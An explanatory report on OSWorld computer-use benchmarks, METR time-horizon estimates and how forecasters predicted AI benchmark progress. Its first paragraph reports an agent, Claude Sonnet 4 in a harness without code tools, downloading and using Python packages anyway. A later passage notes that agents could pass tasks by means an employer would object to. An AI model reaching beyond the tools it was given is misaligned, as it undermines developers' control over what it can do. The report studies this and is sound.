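The official results list Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0%, as having no code tools, but it may still have written code. An agent that can open a terminal window and type can write code whether or not its developers meant it to. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, in a harness without code tools, download Python packages for editing spreadsheets and use them, though it didn't count how often this happened.

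About 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid, which Epoch AI considers a normal rate for an AI benchmark. In one, the stored answer to a calculation was wrong. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires pickup and return at noon. In a third, the user complains that Chrome keeps opening a certain website and asks "What should I do?", but the script gives points only for changing the settings, not for giving advice. Another 10% or so of the tasks rely on live web pages, so they can become harder or impossible when those pages change.

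Many other instructions are merely unclear. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to a group, which adds another reading. One of Epoch AI's researchers thought the task was fatally ambiguous, while the other thought the intended meaning was the best guess. People with more experience making slides found fewer such tasks ambiguous. An agent can gain points here by learning what people usually mean, which is a useful skill in an assistant but has little to do with operating a mouse.

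These flaws also limit what we can learn from the highest scores, and OSWorld-Verified is close to saturation, if it isn't there already. At 90.2%, Intelligence-Indeed's agent failed about 35 of the 361 tasks, roughly as many as would be invalid at the error rate Epoch AI found. The failed tasks and the invalid ones may not be the same, because a faulty script can also pass bad work, and XLANG Lab may have fixed some of the invalid tasks since the audit. But a later agent that scored two points higher would pass about seven more tasks, and it would be hard to tell whether it was better at using computers or at guessing what the scripts accept.

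### Why 72% is not an office worker's score

The students were new to the software, so their 72% doesn't show how well someone who uses it for a living would score. Epoch AI also assumes that invalid tasks, unclear instructions and lack of motivation explain part of their 28% failure rate. XLANG Lab later fixed many of the faulty tasks but kept 72% as the human baseline. Since July 2025, agents have therefore taken the corrected test but been compared with people who took the original. People would probably score higher on the corrected version too.

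The tasks are small. A typical one is one part of a larger activity, such as adding page numbers to a document, and only about 12% need more than 20 actions. Agents did far worse on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks typically take a person more than an hour. Since the scripts don't check the steps taken, an agent could also pass a task in a way that an employer would object to.

The choice of software probably matters less. Most offices use Windows and Microsoft Office, and Epoch AI suspects that agents may be better on popular programs than their OSWorld scores indicate, since developers have more reason to train for them. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 50.2% on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, compared with 62.6% on OSWorld, but the tasks also differ, so the operating system may not explain the whole gap.

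Even with these caveats, scores of 86% and 90% show that the agents of 2026 are clearly better than a capable newcomer at short, well-specified jobs in common programs. They may well be as good as a regular user, but OSWorld has no regular user's score to compare them with.

### Extra steps and long waits

The success rate also leaves out how long the agent takes. In June 2025 Abhyankar and colleagues measured this for the agents of the time. Two graduate students worked out the fewest steps a typical user would need for each of the 369 tasks and checked each other's lists. They then carried out the steps on the virtual machine to confirm that the scripts accepted the result.

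They then weighted each success by efficiency. If a task needs 6 steps and an agent passes it in 12, the agent gets half a point, and a failed task gets nothing. In symbols, the score is the average over all tasks of

*r* × (steps needed ÷ steps taken),

where *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 28.2% on this measure, a factor of about 1.5. For the leading agents as a group, the researchers put the excess at 1.4 to 2.7 times the necessary number of steps.

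That comparison counts each click or piece of typing as one step. A person doesn't study the screen after every click, so Abhyankar and colleagues also counted as one step any group of actions that needs only one look at the screen, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. By that count, Agent S2's score fell to 17.4%.

The extra steps added a lot of time because each one was slow. In a closer study of 37 tasks, calls to the language model for planning and for checking the last action took up 75% to 94% of the time. The agent sent the model its whole history at every step, so a late step could take three times as long as an early one. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a person under 30 seconds.

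These results are for agents that scored about 42% at best, and they soon became outdated. With GPT-5, Agent S2 averaged 39 minutes per task, while Agent S3 averaged 15, made fewer than half as many calls to the model and had a higher success rate. Speed had become a research subject of its own by September 2026, when *cua-speedrun* (2026) introduced a standard way to measure it on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0.

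## METR's comparison of task lengths across domains

Scores of 42% on OSWorld and 70% on a science exam don't show which ability is further ahead, because each percentage depends on how hard the test is. METR put both abilities in the same unit, the time a person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) first did this for software. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving. It put computer use about two years behind, and it remains the most direct measurement of the gap.

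### Timing people on software tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from software engineering and AI research. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing stock trades by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours.

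The team paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and collected over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The team measured each task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeeded, or estimated it if there was no usable attempt. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task.

The models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds: it succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people that long. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

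### The formula

To find an agent's horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the probability is one half.

Take an agent with a horizon of 2 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A half-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + 0.30), or 77%. The same calculation gives these results for other lengths:

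| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 77% |
| 2 minutes | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 23% |
| 1 hour | 5% |

With this slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, so the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 24 seconds, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured about the same ratio, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon.

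The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent takes. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of its results, first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Agent S3's ten attempts at each OSWorld task showed a similar pattern.

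Like OSWorld's human baseline, the horizon depends on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so a two-hour horizon covers roughly the tasks a skilled newcomer can do in two hours. OSWorld's students were newcomers too, which makes the comparison between software and computer use somewhat fairer.

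### From a published score to a horizon

Fitting the curve properly requires an agent's result on each task, or at least on groups of easier and harder tasks. METR had these results for its own software tasks and several other benchmarks. For OSWorld and WebArena it had only overall scores, and a single percentage can't determine both the horizon and the slope.

METR therefore assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its software tasks. It then found the horizon at which the formula, averaged over all the tasks in the benchmark, gave the published score. A longer horizon always raises the predicted score, so only one value fits, which a computer can find by trial and error.

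METR also adjusted the human times for failed attempts by dividing them by the success rate. This gives the expected total time if new people kept trying a task until one succeeded. For OSWorld, it divided every time by 0.7236, the students' overall success rate, which raised the median task time from 112 seconds to about 155.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the assumed slope matters. If every OSWorld task took a person 155 seconds, a score *s* would give

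log₂ *h* = log₂ 155 + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / β,

with *h* in seconds. Here are the horizons for three of the scores from the last section:

| OSWorld score | Slope 0.3 | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.24% (April 2024) | 1.6 seconds | 16 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 42.2% (mid-2025) | 75 seconds | 108 seconds | 125 seconds |
| 90.2% (July 2026) | 7 hours | 34 minutes | 12 minutes |

The slope has little effect on the horizon estimated from the middle score, because that score is close to 50%. The estimate of one to two minutes in mid-2025 is therefore fairly reliable, whatever the true slope. Estimates from the other two scores depend greatly on the slope, and METR warned that its method could produce large errors far from a benchmark's median task length.

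The growth rate of OSWorld's horizon is much less certain than its level. In this simplified version, the doubling time is proportional to the assumed slope. Between April 2024 and June 2025, the horizon would have doubled every 2.5 months with a slope of 0.3, every 5 months with 0.6 and every 8.5 months with 1.0. METR's finding that computer use was improving about as fast as software therefore depends heavily on a slope assumption taken from software.

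METR tested this shortcut on its own software tasks. The horizons it estimated from overall scores alone were within a factor of two of the proper estimates, and usually within 25%. But this was an easy test, because the shortcut assumes a slope of 0.6, which is the average for those same tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope was much steeper than 0.6, and the shortcut made progress look faster than it was.

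METR singled out OSWorld as especially uncertain because it was the study's only computer-use benchmark in which agents worked from images. WebArena's agents could read a page's underlying code. A second image-based benchmark with longer tasks would have given some idea of the slope.

### About 50 times shorter

The human times behind the comparison vary a great deal in quality:

| Benchmark | Subject | Source of the human times |
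|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Software and AI research | Paid professionals, for most tasks |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Two experts' times for each question |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Thomas Kwa of METR, timing himself on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | Kwa's estimate of how to divide a three-hour exam |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's rough times from practising for job interviews |
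| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | Length of people's demonstrations |
| WebArena | Web tasks | Recordings of people doing the tasks |

On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a 100-minute horizon in the other domains would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on these benchmarks. The exact figure varies within the study, from about 50 times shorter in its results to about 100 in its conclusion.

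METR suggested that poor tools for clicking might be part of the reason, since misplaced clicks were the most common error in a sample of failures on OSWorld. It doubted that this explained the low scores on WebArena.

Part of the gap between computer use and mathematics comes from how METR measured task length. METR assumed that the last and hardest question on the Mock AIME exam takes about 24 minutes and that only one in ten strong students would solve it. Dividing the time by that success rate gives four hours, which is longer than the whole exam. The adjustment lengthened OSWorld's computer-use tasks by only 38%. METR didn't adjust its software tasks, because people often failed them for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as giving up. The gap between computer use and software is therefore more convincing than the gap between computer use and mathematics.

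### How a ratio becomes a lag

If two horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and so does the time it takes one to reach the other's old level:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio).

A ratio of 50 is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, about the pace for software in 2024 and early 2025, that takes 23 months, close to METR's estimate of two years. A ratio of 100 would take 27 months. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, a ratio of 50 would take more than three years.

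Earlier software horizons give a rough check. METR originally estimated a software horizon of 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023. Models had therefore passed the one- to two-minute level on software tasks at least two years before they reached it on computer-use tasks in 2025.

The formula treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's later set of 228 software tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose about as METR had assumed. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from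 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

If computer tasks follow the same pattern, the 2025 gap was smaller than it looked. Of the 5.6 doublings between 2 and 100 minutes, 3.9 fall within the range where software tasks barely get harder. An agent that had just reached two-minute tasks might then have quickly moved on to half-hour tasks. But Fithian studied only software, and computer tasks may be different.

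### Driving was slower

METR also looked at Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. It used drivers' reports of how far the car went between disengagements, the moments when a person had to take over or the system switched off. METR converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on motorways. If the system fails at a constant rate, once every *k* minutes on average, its chance of driving for *t* minutes without a failure is exp(−*t*/*k*). That chance falls to one half at *t* = *k* ln 2, so a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

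Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate it grows by a factor of 2.3 in two years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 64. Driving was falling further behind software each year, whereas the gap between computer use and software seemed to stay constant. A forecaster who knew only that a skill was behind couldn't have told whether the gap would widen.

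Driving may be a poor guide to how fast the best systems improve. Drivers can choose to use Tesla's system only in easy conditions, which would make its horizon look longer. METR also thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo didn't publish the data needed to include it.

### METR's reservations

OSWorld was the only clear example of a domain with a short horizon, so METR didn't know whether such domains would generally catch up or stagnate. This matters because the slowest skill may determine when AI can automate a whole job. METR also suspected that people tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster in every domain.

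A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Questions about videos don't meet this condition. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of half an hour to an hour. Extrapolating from these scores would put its time horizon above 1,000 minutes, but a person can skip through an hour-long video to find one fact. METR left video out of its main results for this reason. METR couldn't run the same check on OSWorld because it had only overall scores. The first item on its list of future experiments included getting results for individual OSWorld and WebArena tasks.

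METR expected benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" software tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, although performance on both was improving at similar rates.

### Software horizons in late 2026

Software horizons have since grown so long that METR has struggled to measure them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used 228 tasks instead of 170 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributed the faster growth partly to the mix of tasks, because older models did worse on the new set and recent ones did better.

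These are some of the horizons on the larger set. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
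| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widened because few tasks remained that the models couldn't do. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

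On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. People's times on the new tasks are mostly estimates, so "a week" is a rough figure, but it is still more than 20 times o3's horizon from a year and a half earlier.

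The update also included tasks that a script can't score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers, who judged none of the results good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". But the update had too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

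The day after METR's update, the writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to quantify the difference between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to AI. At 80% success, Naam put the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, as Faisal reports. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. METR hadn't measured those longer horizons directly, so the comparison relied on estimates from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible.

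If Naam is even roughly right, the gap between tidy and messy work within these companies is almost as large as the one METR found between software and computer use in 2025. Different kinds of language work would then have different time horizons, and the size of any lag in computer use would depend on which kind it is compared with.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's comparison across domains with 2026 models. When METR last updated its running list in May, it still referred readers to the July 2025 study for other domains. OSWorld alone wouldn't be enough for a new estimate, because a score of 90% is about as consistent with a horizon of 12 minutes as with one of 7 hours.

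OSWorld 2.0 allows a rough estimate of the slope and the horizon, because its tasks are much longer than OSWorld-Verified's. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 85% on OSWorld-Verified, where the adjusted median task takes a person 155 seconds. The best agent in the first tests of OSWorld 2.0 scored 20.6% on tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. If both scores came from one agent and every task had its benchmark's median length, the slope would be 0.6 and the horizon about 20 minutes. That slope matches METR's assumption, though this may be a coincidence.

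Twenty minutes is about ten times the 2025 horizon for computer use and 36 times shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 on software. That ratio is close to the lower end of the 2025 range. By this estimate, computer use improved about as fast as software and remained well behind it. The uncertainty is large, since the interval for Opus 4.6 alone allows a ratio from 16 to 200. The two computer-use benchmarks also differ in more than task length, a problem METR had pointed out with estimating a slope this way. For example, OSWorld's times come from people new to the programs, while those for OSWorld 2.0 are for skilled users.

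Some evidence also suggests that the time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for agents less well in computer use than in software. *OSWorld 2.0* sorted its tasks by how long they take a person and how hard they were for agents. Longer tasks were generally harder, but of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. These percentages could come from as few as nine tasks. The researchers concluded that time horizons from software carry over only partly to computer use, because agents also have to cope with and respond to what is on the screen.

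People's times on a computer also include delays that have little to do with difficulty. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers five operating systems, people averaged 46 steps and 207 seconds per task on Android, but 89 steps and 165 seconds on macOS. Its researchers attribute such differences partly to slow responses and the time programs take to open. Two tasks that are equally hard for an agent could therefore have quite different lengths on METR's scale.

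## What forecasters predicted for benchmark scores

METR measured the gap in computer use after it had opened, but forecasts made before the results were known show whether people expected it. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters greatly underestimated progress in language and mathematics. Forecasts for 2025 were much closer, but they were too low for computer use and too high for coding.

### A 2021 contest on mathematics and exam questions

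In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. Two were for language models: MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two were for vision models, which had to recognise what happens in a video or classify images that someone has altered to fool them. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Their forecasts for the first year turned out as follows:

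| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. By June 2022, models were about three years ahead of that forecast.

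Forecasters predicted that the best MATH score would be 12.7% when the question closed on 30 June 2022. Google announced its Minerva model that day, raising the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been almost six points too high instead of about 38 points too low. Benchmark scores often jump like this, so one year's error can depend more on when a model is released than on the forecasters' judgment.

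The prizes were also small, at about $20 per forecaster for each question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The score from June 2022 was already near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Forecasts improved in the second year. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of forecasts with the results from June 2023, when the best MATH score was 69.6%. He had registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and both results fell well within his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but GPT-4's MMLU score was far above their range.

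Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check them. For MATH, he had listed several possible sources of improvement and expected only some to work out, but most did. He had also forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data.

The rules on tools mattered for MATH, as they later did for OSWorld. By August 2023 GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, but that score didn't count because the forecasting questions assumed that models had no calculator. Models soon passed 84.3% anyway. Barnett (2021) had asked Metaculus users to predict the best score before 2025 in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and that score turned out to be 94.8%. Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52% by the middle of 2025.

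### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, brought together 169 forecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of forecasting other questions. They had to explain their forecasts and try to persuade each other.

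Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
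| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal level at the olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, so their Brier score for the question is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' score is 0.84. Metaculus forecasters also expected a longer wait. After the MATH result in 2022, their forecast for an olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to about seven, but it took three.

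The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were especially far off. At about the time Minerva reached 50%, they gave a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt thinks some may have run out of time to account for the new result. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later rounds, but not by enough.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't expect slow progress in everything. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The program had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that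 change slowly.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. A forecasting analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites an earlier check of 64 AI questions from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The large misses came afterwards, as language models improved. Neither Steinhardt's contest nor the tournament's AI results included a computer-use benchmark, so they cannot show whether people would have misjudged computer use by as much.

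### 421 forecasters for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a later survey that did cover computer use. In total, 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey and recruited most of the respondents through social media and its newsletter.

Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, found that 73% of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They were not a cross-section of experts, and were probably more likely than other groups to expect too much of AI in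 2025.

The survey covered five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks in AI research, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert. The gains in the last two columns are the differences from the baseline:

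| Benchmark | Baseline | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 33.0 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27.0 | 47.0 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 38.0 | 38.7 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The gain on OSWorld was 35% larger than the median forecast, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified was 22% smaller. So these forecasters underestimated progress in computer use and overestimated progress in coding. People who had been too impressed by computer-use demonstrations would probably have made the opposite errors.

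SWE-bench scores had less room to rise, so it also helps to compare the share of remaining failures that agents eliminated. The forecasters expected agents to eliminate 47% of their failures on OSWorld and 73% on SWE-bench, but they actually eliminated 64% and 58%. By this measure, coding and computer use improved at about the same rate, though the forecasters had expected coding to improve much faster.

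That comparison depends on the baseline for coding. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7% on SWE-bench. Relative to that score, coding agents eliminated only about a third of their failures in 2025, and the SWE-bench forecast looks even more optimistic. Cybench also makes it harder to generalize about coding, because its hacking tasks involve a lot of coding and its forecast was 20 points too low.

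The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was nearly perfect, partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. The median was about 30 points too low among forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had scored about 24%, and about 10 points too high among those made afterwards.

### The forecasters' reasons

Respondents who gave high forecasts for OSWorld tended to see its tasks as engineering problems that more time and effort would solve. Those who gave low forecasts thought the tasks required skill with images, which language models were bad at. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated because an agent can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, though few people knew that at the time. Some forecasters may therefore have been right about how hard it is to use a graphical interface and still underestimated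 the score.

Forecasters expected high scores on SWE-bench because reasoning models suited its problems and companies were training hard for it. Some also argued that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right, and found it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%. Together, the models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems, so a single system would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach the forecast of 88%.

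Many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because these would attract scrutiny. They were wrong about what companies would disclose, and knowing more about AI wouldn't necessarily have prevented that mistake.

Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

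### What counts as the OSWorld result

Epoch AI first listed the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The corrected figure matches the December 2025 score of Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For that score, Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task, and a judge model chose one.

AI Digest's rules excluded some scores based on multiple attempts. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that it refused to count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench because it believed o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem, with a success if any one of them passed. A programmer at work can't see the hidden tests that would show which attempt to keep. Agent S3's judge couldn't see such tests either, and only the attempt it chose counted. Manifold's betting market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* used the survey's question and its answer.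 It admitted any system that worked within realistic limits and had no unfair advantage over the people tested, and it paid out on 70% to 80%.

The correction doubled the forecasters' apparent error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. In single attempts, Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 scored 66.0%. Respondents had made their forecasts for the original OSWorld, and the repair in July 2025 raised some agents' scores by up to eight points. If it raised Agent S3's score by eight points, the agent would have scored about 58% in single attempts on the original test, close to the forecast of 60%. However, Steel.dev lists another agent at 76.26% in October 2025, and counting that score would have made the error larger. The forecasters probably didn't overestimate computer use, but it's less certain that they greatly underestimated it.

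A few people on Metaculus answered the same questions with more information. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median of 72.3% from 11 forecasters by June 2025, almost exactly the final result. OpenAI's Operator had reached 38.1% by then. The extra information helped less on coding. A list of the survey's questions on Metaculus shows a median of 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified from 12 forecasters, slightly further from the result than the original survey's forecast.

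### Revenue

The survey's respondents were much less accurate about revenue than about most benchmarks. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The survey caused part of the error by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI put the total at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the right starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

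Public concern about technology rose less than forecasters expected. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Even someone who knew every benchmark score in advance could have gotten this wrong.

### AI 2027's footnotes

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which gives a much more detailed timeline than the survey. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI speeds up AI research until, in 2027, the AI surpasses people at everything. Most of the scenario is narrative, but its footnotes contain checkable forecasts.

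The first concerns the "stumbling agents" of mid-2025, which can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses but struggle to find many users. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that these agents would score 65% on OSWorld, up from Operator's 38%, and that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. In another footnote they predicted 80% on OSWorld for a later model, Agent-1, along with 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench. (They describe 70% on OSWorld as the level of a skilled non-expert in the first of these footnotes, and 80% as that level in the other.)

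Neither footnote gives an exact date, but one of the scenario's co-authors later explained that each figure was meant for the end of its period. The scenario divides each year into three periods, so "mid-2025" means the end of August, and "early 2026", when Agent-1 goes on sale, means the end of April. OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in "late 2025", so the forecast could also mean that the model scores 80% inside the company by December 2025. That reading is less certain because OpenBrain keeps improving Agent-1 before releasing it, and outsiders don't know what real companies' unreleased models could do.

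Here is when agents reached each level, using the dated OSWorld-Verified scores:

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 65% on OSWorld | End of August 2025 | 60.8% in August; 69.9% on 3 October with ten attempts per task; 66.0% by December with one |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | End of August 2025 | 74.5% in August; 80.9% by the end of the year |
| 80% on OSWorld | End of April 2026 | 75.0% in March; 85.0% in June |

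Kokotajlo and colleagues overestimated progress in both computer use and coding in mid-2025, but they overestimated coding by more. They predicted that the best OSWorld score would rise 26.9 points from 38.1% in April, and it had risen 22.7 points by the end of August. They predicted a 13-point rise on SWE-bench Verified, measured from the 72% that their group now uses as its baseline, and the best score rose 2.5 points. The AI Digest respondents had also overestimated coding relative to computer use, with forecasts that were too low on OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

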